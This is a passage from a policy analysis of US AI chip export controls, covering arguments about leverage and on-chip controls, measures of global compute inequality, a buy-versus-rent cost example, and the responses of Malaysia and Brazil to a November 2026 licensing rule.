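2. Most countries get their compute, as chips or as a cloud service, from companies that the US government can regulate.
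3. A government that can cut off something another country needs can attach conditions to it, openly or not.
4. Chip controls therefore give Washington influence over the policies of countries that depend on American compute.

Gökhan Ereli, writing for TRENDS Research & Advisory in June 2026, bases this argument on the British scholar Susan Strange's distinction between relational and structural power. Relational power is the ability to make another state do something, while structural power is the ability to set the framework within which other states act. Strange found structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. Ereli argues that compute is becoming a fifth domain, or more precisely the material base of the other four, because armies, factories, banks and researchers all increasingly use it.

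His other source is "weaponised interdependence", a concept Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. They observed that globalisation routes most cross-border activity through a few hubs, such as the payment-messaging system SWIFT. Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The November 2026 rule is a modest example of both. Exporters must report the chips they send to American companies in the five listed countries, so BIS will learn how much capacity those companies are installing. BIS can also refuse a licence to anyone else there.

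A supplier can end cloud access to AI more quickly than access through imported chips. The Cairo Review notes that nobody can take back a chip once it has arrived, whereas a company can cut off access to a model that customers use over the internet. A licence refusal therefore limits a country's future capacity, while a cloud cut-off would stop work that is already running. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) stresses the second risk. Almost every state outside the United States and China uses frontier AI through foreign cloud services and interfaces, so its continued access depends on decisions by foreign companies and governments.

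There is some evidence that Washington has used chips as leverage. According to Kumar, the AI Diffusion Rule let a second-tier government double its national cap by agreeing to align its own export controls with American security standards. Ereli points to the Gulf deals of May 2025, which bundled chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Raj Shekhar, who works for India's software industry association, criticized the rule but took such bargaining for granted. In an essay for ORF America, he advised Washington to offer other countries support with AI infrastructure in exchange for concessions such as data, lower tariffs on American exports or less reliance on Chinese imports. He thought the rule wasted this influence, but he did not object to Washington having it.

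#### The declared target is diversion to China

The US government responds that it wants to keep chips from China and does not want to run other countries' policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its November press release that the United States is committed to promoting global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Parts of the rule support this. The limit on remote access applies to customers from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so a Thai data centre that has obtained its chips can rent them to any number of Thai hospitals.

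Shekhar accepts much of this. He would accept the earlier controls on China, as well as controls on countries that help China get around them, if Washington identifies those countries from evidence rather than speculation. That is a useful test. Singapore arguably meets it, given American suspicions about Megaspeed, though suspicion of one company is weak grounds for a rule about a whole country. BIS has published nothing that shows Brazil meets it.

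The change of policy towards China makes the answer harder to accept. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now considers sales of the newer H200 to China case by case, so a Brazilian laboratory may reasonably wonder why it needs a licence meant to keep an H100 from reaching China. BIS could reply that the most advanced chips remain off limits, and that its conditions on Chinese buyers would mean little if those buyers could get the same chips elsewhere without conditions. That is a fair defence of controls on diversion, but the controls still give Washington influence that it can use for other purposes. The threat of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion already links chips to trade.

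#### Supplier power wears away

A different reply is that chokepoint power undermines itself. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* says that export restrictions hurt immediately because buyers can't quickly qualify a new supplier, but also give governments a reason to build new capacity. Brookings expected Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates to invest in supply chains that avoid American jurisdiction and to form closer technology ties with China.

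If that is right, restricting chips may reduce dependence on the United States over time, which is the opposite of what critics usually claim. Many critics argue both that the controls entrench dependence and that they backfire by creating rivals, but these claims are compatible only if they apply to different countries. India can afford to try to develop its own processors, but Laos cannot, and its realistic alternative to an American supplier is a Chinese one, which would make it dependent on China instead. The political argument therefore applies to large countries mostly in the years before alternatives mature, and to small countries with no obvious end date.

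### Controls built into the chips

At present, a country that owns its chips is fairly safe from being cut off. Some American analysts have proposed adding features to AI chips that would change this. The features would let a third party monitor how, and how much, someone uses the chips and, in some versions, shut them down remotely. Washington could impose such features worldwide as a condition of export through the foreign direct product rule. Jai Vipra, then a fellow at the law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, argues against the proposals in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*.

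Vipra's first worry is function creep, in which a tool spreads beyond its original purpose. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government could justify a shutdown feature by the risk of weapons development, then use it against ordinary commercial activity, for instance to protect a favoured company from competition.

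She also argues that buyers would no longer really own what they had paid for. Software companies already use licences to limit what customers do with products after the sale, and hardware controls would extend such limits to the machines a country uses to train its models. A laboratory could have the chips in its own building and still need someone else's permission to keep using them.

Supporters of the idea say that countries could use the same features to verify one another's AI training, which would make international agreements easier. Vipra replies that nobody could check whether the United States was also making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping a secret way into everyone else's. She cites international relations research that found trust comes before agreements rather than resulting from them. She also expects the controls to push other countries into building separate industries,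 and points to China's progress in chips and to work by India, China and the European Union on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design.

The case for export controls rests on how much harm AI could do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", combining export controls with security features in the chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. It argues that governments can track chips because they are physical objects, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. Export controls helped to make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare, and the paper expects them to limit what rogue actors can do with AI. The comparison will not reassure readers in India, where the uranium regime is the standard example of unfair treatment.

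Vipra's objections about ownership and abuse apply fully to remote shutdown, which would let Washington disable chips that a country had already bought, but only weakly to a location check. A chip that could only confirm its location might help developing countries. If BIS could see that a processor was still in São Paulo, it would have less reason to require a licence for every Brazilian buyer. However, Vipra's point about function creep is a reason to doubt that location checks would stay separate from shutdown.

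### An example: should a laboratory buy or rent?

Suppose a national laboratory wants to use 64 H100s, in eight servers of eight, to adapt open-weight models to local languages and crop diseases. It can buy the cluster or rent the same capacity from an American cloud company. The prices below are round numbers invented to illustrate the decision.

**Cost.** Buying and installing the equipment costs $40,000 per chip, and electricity, cooling and staff cost another $5,000 per chip each year. Over four years that comes to $60,000 per chip, or $3.84 million for the cluster. Renting costs $2.50 per chip for each hour of use. The laboratory breaks even when

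hours of use per chip = cost of owning ÷ hourly rent = 60,000 ÷ 2.50 = 24,000

Over four years, or 35,040 hours, owning is cheaper than renting only if the chips are busy more than about 68% of the time. At 30% use, renting costs about $1.7 million, less than half the price of owning. If poor infrastructure means the laboratory needs generators that double its running costs, the break-even point rises to 91%. If competition pushes the average rent down to $1.70, owning is never cheaper, even if the chips run day and night.

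An owner of chips controls which jobs run first, keeps sensitive data on site, trains its own engineers and can keep working if relations with Washington sour. But in Brazil and other places that need a licence, the owner may also need permission to pass the chips to a university in the same country, because that counts as a transfer.

Those who rent computing power can get some of the benefits of owning it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on them within local policy. A laboratory that keeps copies of its data at home and uses open-weight models can move to another provider if one raises its prices. Switching offers less protection against a decision by the US government, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have to obey the same order.

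**If BIS refuses the licence.** The result depends on where the laboratory is:

- In Kenya it needs no licence unless a special restriction applies, such as an Entity List designation. It can decide on cost and control alone.
- In Brazil it needs a licence to buy, but an American cloud company with a data centre in São Paulo does not. If BIS refuses, the laboratory can rent identical chips in the same country. The refusal changes who owns them and has little effect on what the laboratory can compute. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, notes that the November rule also deleted an exception for small orders, so the modest size of the cluster may not help.
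- In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, BIS presumes that it will refuse. The American company's exemption doesn't apply there either, so the laboratory would have to rent from a data centre abroad. Its 64 chips amount to about 1 million TPP, a twelfth of the threshold for remote access, so that route stays open.

The Brazilian case supports the economic argument most directly, because the rule favours renting even where the laboratory would save money by owning. Even without a refusal, the laboratory will rent if its equipment grant expires at the end of the budget year before BIS has answered.

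## How unequal is access to computing power, and how much of the gap do export controls cause?

Critics who say that chip controls entrench dependence assume that poorer countries have very little compute and that the controls are part of the reason. Every available measure confirms the shortage. The controls have clearly reduced China's access to advanced chips, and they stop some of the world's poorest countries from buying them. But across most of Africa, Latin America and South Asia, the gap predates the controls and mostly has other causes.

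### Where the chips are

The most recent count by country comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026. About 10% was in China, including chips made there. The remaining 18% or so was in the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf monarchies.

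World computing capacity has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chip performance in multiples of one H100 chip. At that growth rate, a country that buys nothing for a year loses about 70% of its share of the world total.

Data centres' power capacity is a second measure of the gap, and it is often public when their chip purchases aren't. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. If companies build what they have announced, the American share will reach 73% by 2030, and ten countries will have 93% of the total. The paper's 2030 figure for China, 2.5 gigawatts, is hard to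 believe because it is less than double the United Kingdom's 1.4. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses a different dataset, treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about the country's computing infrastructure is public.

Smuggling makes the national totals even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Some of these chips seem to have passed through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding up shipments to Malaysia would therefore overstate how much computing power the country has.

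For the poorest countries, the best figures come from the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 digital progress report. It uses the TOP500, a public list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In June 2025, high-income countries had 97% of the list's computing capacity. China had 2%, which is probably an underestimate. The rest of the developing world, with 65% of the world's population, had 1%, and Sub-Saharan Africa's share rounds to zero. But the TOP500 is a weak guide to AI computing capacity, since it leaves out most of the private clusters used for AI and includes many machines built for other scientific work.

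### Which countries host AI in the cloud

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) counted cloud regions, the clusters of connected data centres where customers can choose to run their work, because national totals don't show what a developer can use close to home. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered.

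Only 30 countries had a region with any of the chips. The United States, China and 15 others offered the H100 or its predecessor, the A100, which developers can use to train large models. The researchers call this group the "Compute North", although it includes India. The "Compute South" consists of another 13 countries, among them Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, that had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is adequate for inference. All other countries were a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips from these six companies.

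The method counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and it leaves out Google's own processors. Cloud companies keep chip numbers secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed would or could supply them. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably hold more of any given chip, so a full count would probably widen the gap.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the census with nine companies, three of them European, that together have about 70% of the world market. It found 132 AI-capable regions in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had hardware good enough for training, and the other nine had hardware suited only to inference. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Two years earlier, Argentina, Chile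 and Peru each had a region with V100s. The companies may have retired those chips, or the later census may not have counted them, but in either case the three countries had not gained more advanced chips from these companies.

### Located in a country or owned by it

Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three questions that governments tend to conflate when they talk about sovereign compute: whether the data centre is on the country's territory, whether a domestic company runs it, and whose chips it uses. An Amazon data centre in São Paulo is on Brazilian territory, but its operator and chips are foreign. If sovereign compute requires both a data centre on the country's territory and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it in the census. Counting small local cloud companies, which the census leaves out, might add a few more countries.

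Hardly anyone qualifies on chips. Most of the chips in the census are Nvidia's, and TRENDS Research & Advisory cites an estimate that Nvidia has 88% of the world market for AI graphics processors.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on who operates data centres. It uses news articles, government announcements and industry reports to identify 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American-operated share was 56% by value. Projects with a confirmed domestic operator made up only 11% of the total value.

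They couldn't identify any operator for another 36%, so the true domestic share may be much higher than 11%. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and cover rich countries as well as poor ones. Still, every graphics processor that Richardson and colleagues could identify in an AI project was an American design.

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most developers of frontier models run them on other companies' chips, according to Epoch AI's notes on the data, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it. For example, none of these counts would include a Kenyan start-up that rents chips in Virginia. The maps therefore make access look more unequal than it is. Control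 is probably more unequal than they suggest, because foreigners own much of the capacity in poorer countries.

### What keeps compute out of poorer countries?

A current Nvidia chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, according to the World Bank, and a large AI data centre can cost billions. Investors in developing countries often lack that much capital, and foreign investors worry about political instability and unpredictable regulation. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments, too, have little room for expensive AI industrial policies because of high public debt.

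Renting for one project is a different matter. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which looks at Brazil and Mexico, assumes a training budget of 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024 that is now well behind the frontier. If a training run achieves 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, about 990 trillion operations a second, it needs

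chip-hours = 3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 2.1 million

That would cost about $5 million at the hypothetical rent of $2.50 an hour used in the laboratory example above, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. Brazil or Mexico could afford that. Lack of money is a much better explanation for why a country has no large data centre than for why it has never trained a model.

Many developing countries can't provide the steady electricity supply that data centres need. The World Bank cites a 2020 study by the International Energy Agency that found significant energy-security problems in more than 60% of developing countries. Low electricity prices don't make up for other disadvantages, though. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, finds that Kyrgyzstan could produce compute more cheaply than any other country in the study. But Kyrgyzstan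 has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in the sector. Malaysia, India and Brazil, which attract the most investment among developing economies, rank in the middle on cost.

Data centres need skilled people to keep them running and get useful work out of them. The World Bank describes a shortage of technicians, made worse when trained people leave for richer countries, but doesn't estimate how much investment is lost as a result. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, a second working paper for the Bank (Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, 2026), lists a large skilled workforce among the advantages of countries that specialise in cloud services. Because this finding describes countries that have succeeded, it doesn't show that training more engineers would bring data centres to Senegal.

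**Demand.** A cluster has to stay busy to pay for itself. IFC's *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (2026), from the World Bank's private-sector arm, lists strong demand from businesses and consumers, along with large anchor customers, among the things that attract investors. The World Bank's figures on who hosts data centres and who buys American cloud services suggest how thin that demand is:

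| Income group | Share of co-location data-centre capacity, June 2025 | Share of US cloud exports bought, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 2% |
| Low | Under 0.1% | About 0% |

(Co-location data centres are buildings where companies rent space for their own servers.)

Poorer countries take a smaller share of American cloud exports (right-hand column) than of data-centre capacity. If chip controls were the main obstacle, one would expect these countries to own little compute and rent a lot, because renting didn't require a US licence. A Ghanaian company, for example, could rent a server in Virginia in 2023 without one. The figures have a serious weakness, because they cover all cloud services, not just AI, and the recorded exports of $8.3 billion equal only 4% of the three big American providers' revenue. Low incomes also hold down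 purchases of almost everything. Still, these data give no sign of a large unmet demand that spills over into renting.

Early demand can also determine where computing power stays concentrated. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said that cloud companies put their best chips in the United States because the first big group of companies training large models was there. Developers elsewhere could send their training work to those machines with little loss of performance, so the cloud companies had no reason to install similar machines in Lima or Lagos. Inference is less concentrated because users of services such as voice assistants notice the delay when the server is far away.

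Host governments cause some of the gap in computing power. Unclear rules on where companies may store data put off cloud providers, according to the World Bank, and outdated procurement rules can prevent public agencies from becoming customers. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12% of the projects they studied. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems in the host country and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or semiconductors. Some projects evidently struggled to get chips, but the paper's summary groups the four shortages together, so the number is unclear. Malaysia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya had above-average rates of setbacks, as did Ireland, the Netherlands, France and Japan. These rates may understate the problems in countries with the worst power grids, because nobody tries to build there.

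### Lokshin's model of the compute trade

Michael Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, wanted to know whether developing countries with cheap energy could sell compute abroad, much as others sell oil. His model, published in July 2026, covers 85 countries and works roughly as follows:

1. Each country has a production cost for an hour's use of a chip, made up of hardware, electricity and the data centre itself. Lokshin removes energy subsidies, which make some countries look cheaper than they are.
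2. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost and has a world price. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20% between countries, however much their electricity prices vary.
3. Buyers can have a model trained anywhere at no extra cost, but inference becomes less valuable with distance because users have to wait longer for answers.
4. Buyers also add a "sovereignty premium" for countries they distrust. It differs for each pair of buyer and seller.
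5. Buyers compare the delivered prices, and no country can sell more than its capacity allows.

In outline, the comparison in the last step is

delivered price = production cost × latency factor × trust factor

where the latency factor is 1 for training. Suppose an hour costs $2.50 to produce in Germany and 12% less, or $2.20, in Kyrgyzstan. If German buyers distrust Kyrgyz data centres enough to treat their compute as 15% more expensive, the delivered price rises to $2.53 and the Kyrgyz advantage disappears. (These prices are invented, but the 12% comes from the low end of Lokshin's range.)

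Higher financing costs can do the same damage. In Lokshin's comparison, a local operator in a developing country that pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large cloud company from a rich country spends about $0.29 more per chip-hour. That is roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers.

Without the trust premium, several developing countries are among the cheapest suppliers. Once Lokshin adds it, they lose nearly all their potential exports to rich countries. He concludes that the binding constraint is "institutional credibility rather than electricity prices". Institutional credibility here means data rules that courts enforce, stable regulation, power contracts that investors trust, access to finance, and geopolitical alignment with buyers.

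There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the model is about exports, and a Kenyan data centre that serves Kenyan hospitals doesn't need the trust of foreign buyers. Second, Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that several inputs are his own estimates. One is an index of grid reliability that combines a governance score, his own rating of each grid and an adjustment for sanctions. Because the inputs already partly reflect institutions, it is less surprising that institutions matter in the results.

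"Geopolitical alignment" is the item on his list that is hardest to separate from export controls, because Washington also considers a country's alignment when it decides who may buy chips. BIS is likely to distrust licence applications from the same countries that American buyers distrust, and the model isn't designed to separate the two effects. It also assumes a single world price for hardware, although a buyer whose licence BIS refuses can't legally buy an American chip at any price.

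### What the timing shows

Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that export controls can't explain why countries other than China mostly had older chips. The controls targeted China until November 2023, so they didn't limit how many A100s a cloud company could put in Nairobi, Lima or Jakarta. The A100 had been on sale since 2020. Yet in October 2023, just before the controls spread to more countries, the researchers found no A100s in the African and Latin American regions they surveyed.

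Supercomputers were concentrated in a few countries decades before AI chip controls existed, so those controls can't have caused the pattern. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), which uses more than 30 years of TOP500 data, finds that the number of countries on the list rose sharply until the mid-2010s and has since levelled off at 56. Computing power remained very unevenly distributed, with four countries holding 74% of it in 2023. Older export controls may have contributed a little to this concentration, as India's trouble over the Cray suggests.

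The worldwide caps of January 2025 can't have caused the gap directly either, since no exporter ever had to comply with them.

Comparing countries points the same way. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, both D:1 countries, face the same licence requirement. Armenia is installing 50,000 graphics processors as part of a $4 billion investment, according to Lokshin, while Kyrgyzstan has its 5 megawatts. The licence requirement alone can't account for the difference. (It does mean that Armenia's project depends on Washington's approval, which is the critics' political argument.)

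China has about 17% of the world's people and 10% of the AI compute that Epoch AI counted. Everyone outside China and the United States, about 79% of the world's people, shares 18%. China therefore has more than twice as much compute per person as this group, even though the group includes many rich countries and China is the main target of the controls. A large market, local chip companies and heavy investment evidently matter more than unrestricted access to Nvidia chips.

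### Where the controls do have an effect

The controls may still do harm, because a rule can discourage investment even if nobody ever enforces it. Investors in data centres plan years ahead and need to replace their chips every few years. Between January and May 2025, an Indian or Nigerian investor had to allow for a national cap on chips. Since November 2026, the same investor has had to consider that their country might join Brazil on the new rule's list.

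By Lokshin's figure, adding 10 percentage points to the financing rate adds $0.29 to the cost of a chip-hour, or about 3 cents per point. If lenders wanted two extra points because a future licence refusal might leave them with an outdated data centre, the extra 6 cents would nearly equal the whole difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. With cost differences this small, the mere possibility that Washington will refuse a licence could plausibly decide where a project goes.

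Investment figures show no obvious sign that export controls deterred investment. Foreign direct investment in data centres exceeded $310 billion worldwide in 2025, and Lokshin cites large projects such as Google's $15 billion investment in India and OpenAI's $25 billion proposal for Argentina. Both countries were in the AI Diffusion Rule's second tier. But Google and OpenAI are American, and the rule mainly burdened non-American companies. The figures would also miss any projects that local investors abandoned, in Accra for example.

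**Embargoed countries.** The limits are much stricter for the poor countries on the D:5 list, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and South Sudan, where BIS refuses licences by default. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's co-location capacity, and those without an embargo are hardly better supplied than those with one. Lifting the controls would therefore probably bring few chips to South Sudan, though it would matter a lot to the occasional university or company that has the money and electricity but can't buy them.

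For a country like the Congo, the chip controls restrict ownership and local capacity more than access to computing power. A Congolese company could rent just under the November rule's threshold for remote access, about 760 H100s, and finish the DeepSeek-sized training run in just under four months.

Iran's case differs because broader American sanctions also apply to it. The World Bank counts it among the middle-income countries with a decent number of servers and data centres, so it has demand and some infrastructure. None of the six cloud companies in the 2023 census had AI chips there. Restrictions probably explain a good part of Iran's shortage, but it is hard to say how much is due to the chip rules rather than the broader sanctions.

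The effect of export controls is clearest in China. In the 2023 census, China had 27 AI-capable cloud regions and the United States had 22, but none of the Chinese regions offered an H100 and only nine offered an A100. The smuggling estimates also show that buyers wanted many more chips than they could legally get. This evidence is relevant to the Global South's compute gap only if China counts as part of the Global South.

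### What share of the gap can anyone assign to the controls?

There is no single share, because the answer depends on the country.

Export controls directly cause almost none of the gap in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Peru and the many other countries that have never faced an enforced general licence requirement, though refusals to particular buyers, such as local subsidiaries of Chinese companies, may add a little. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from investment that the threat of controls put off. The new licence requirement for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand can't explain any of the measured gap, since every count above predates 19 November 2026, but it may well explain part of a future gap.

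Countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam, Egypt and Pakistan, have probably lost some chips to the licence requirement. For a few countries in these groups, it is unclear whether the controls reduced or increased supply, because Gulf governments used negotiations over chips to win large American-backed projects. The controls account for a large part of the shortage in China. In the poorest embargoed countries, they block nearly all legal purchases of advanced chips but probably account for only a small part of the shortage.

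Expressing "small" and "large" as percentages would require an estimate of how many chips each country would have bought without the controls. Neither the Oxford censuses nor the World Bank's chapter includes one, and Lokshin's model addresses a different question. Such an estimate would depend on how many licences BIS had refused for each country. It would also depend on how many buyers never applied because they expected a refusal, which would be the hardest number to establish, and how many of them had the money and electricity to go ahead.

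## How have developing-country governments responded?

Developing-country governments have to plan around the chip controls whether or not the controls caused today's gap in computing power. Malaysia has asked its data centres to follow the American rules while publicly bargaining over them. Brazil is challenging US tariffs at the World Trade Organization but has been more cautious about chips. India spent 2025 and early 2026 negotiating for better access to chips.

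### Malaysia

Of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026, Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data-centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that this was 35.2% of all approved investment in that period. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each, so it would be risky for Malaysia to alienate either Washington or Beijing.

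The planned figures probably overstate what companies will build. Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's minister for investment, trade and industry, put the maximum power demand of the country's 117 approved data centres at 23,500 megawatts. That covers data centres of every kind, many of them unfinished, but the whole world had only about 13,800 megawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, by the estimate cited earlier. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules. He is one anonymous source, and some of that capacity might never have been built even without the rules.

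Investors haven't left, but a property consultant in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the building is going on, said they had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Data centres that mainly serve online shops and social media may be less exposed, which fits the rule's exemption for recommender systems. In The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026), Malaysian industry leaders ask for guidance and support rather than government resistance.

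#### What Malaysia has done

Malaysia began controlling AI chip shipments well before BIS listed it. In July 2025 it started requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS issued its rule, the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of such chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

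After the rule came out, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with it. Some headlines said "must", but he was stating a policy and doesn't seem to have issued a legal order. He presented the rule as good for business because it would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. The ministry would inform all 117 projects once it had the official details.

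The ministry's most concrete step concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. On 24 November, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. The ministry then had Malaysia's investment agency tell data centres not to host these firms, lease them space or provide them services. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) calls this an order, while *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) calls it an advisory. If it was only an advisory, operators who followed it probably feared American penalties more than Malaysian ones.

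Malaysian officials haven't accepted that their country is a smuggling route. Johari said on 18 November that he had received no evidence of data-centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of American rules, though Malaysia was already investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Megaspeed denies the allegations. According to Tan, the New York Times has reported that Speedmatrix, one of the blacklisted firms, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Such rentals could be lawful until the November rule, so this alone wouldn't prove Washington's case.

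#### The missing customer list

On 1 December Johari complained to parliament that Washington expected Malaysia to enforce rules, and asked how his officials could do so "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He proposed that the Americans "give us a list". The News International reports that Malaysian customs officers and regulators lack complete records of Nvidia's customers in the country, and with a list they could track shipments and check that processors stay where they are supposed to be.

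This is a reasonable complaint about chips that are already in Malaysia. The 2025 permit covers chips leaving the country, so Malaysian officials can't use it to find out who brought them in. The complaint is also awkward for BIS, which threatens countries that tolerate evasion. It is hard to justify punishing a government for missing a shipment if US officials knew the buyer's name and didn't share it.

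The complaint is weaker for future shipments. Malaysia approves the data centres and could make operators declare their processors, which the law under consideration might require. BIS will soon have much of the list Johari wants, because it will receive licence applications for sales to most companies and monthly reports on sales to American ones. Washington would lose little by sharing that information, although companies usually expect licence applications to stay confidential.

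#### The condition Anwar accepted

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said he would not accept a similar restriction on companies from China or any other country, which must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he had already told President Trump so at a meeting in Manila.

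News reports present this as Malaysia's answer to the BIS rule, but the condition he described is quite different:

| | Condition Anwar described | BIS licence rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips that American companies make in Malaysia | Advanced AI chips, most of them made in Taiwan |
| Direction of trade | Out of Malaysia | Into Malaysia |
| Restricted companies | American manufacturers | Buyers without a US headquarters or parent |
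| Requirement | Export only to the United States | Exporter must obtain a BIS licence |

Anwar accepts a limit on American companies but not on anyone else, whereas BIS exempts American companies and restricts everyone else. His position doesn't help a Malaysian cloud company that wants to buy a thousand Nvidia processors, because the company still needs a licence.

Malaysia cannot refuse the licence requirement, because American law imposes it on the exporter. Anwar can refuse a demand that Malaysia itself keep Chinese companies out, but the BIS rule contains no such demand, and a Chinese firm may still build a factory in Malaysia under it. He may have been describing a separate part of the trade talks, because he said the condition was subject to existing agreements. He also mentioned concerns about the data-centre restrictions, but the limit he set in parliament was about manufacturing.

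In an earlier interview with the South China Morning Post, he said it was "fair" for Washington to forbid an American company to export to China, because that is a matter between the company and its government, but that this would not stop Malaysia from working with Chinese investors. In The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026), he denied tilting towards Beijing, though he generally found it easier to deal with. He also wanted foreign investors to pay if they needed the government's help in protecting their supply chains: "You pay. We are getting smart as a business."

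By 6 December he sounded less relaxed, calling the matter quite worrying but under control for the moment, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Starting with chip manufacturers is slightly odd because the rule most directly affects data centres, which employ far fewer people than chip factories.

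Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position, because it would strengthen its members' arguments. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), he had raised the subject with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president. Negotiations with Washington were continuing.

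### Brazil

The Brazilian government said in its first public response that it was studying the new BIS rule's effects. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported this on 17 November, the day after the rule was issued. Brazilian journalists and economists were much less restrained.

Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that BIS gives the same general reason for all five countries, a higher risk of diversion. BIS names no Brazilian company and presents no evidence of diversion in Brazil. Queiroz calls the listing preventive and stresses that a licence requirement is not an embargo, a distinction some other commentators overlook.

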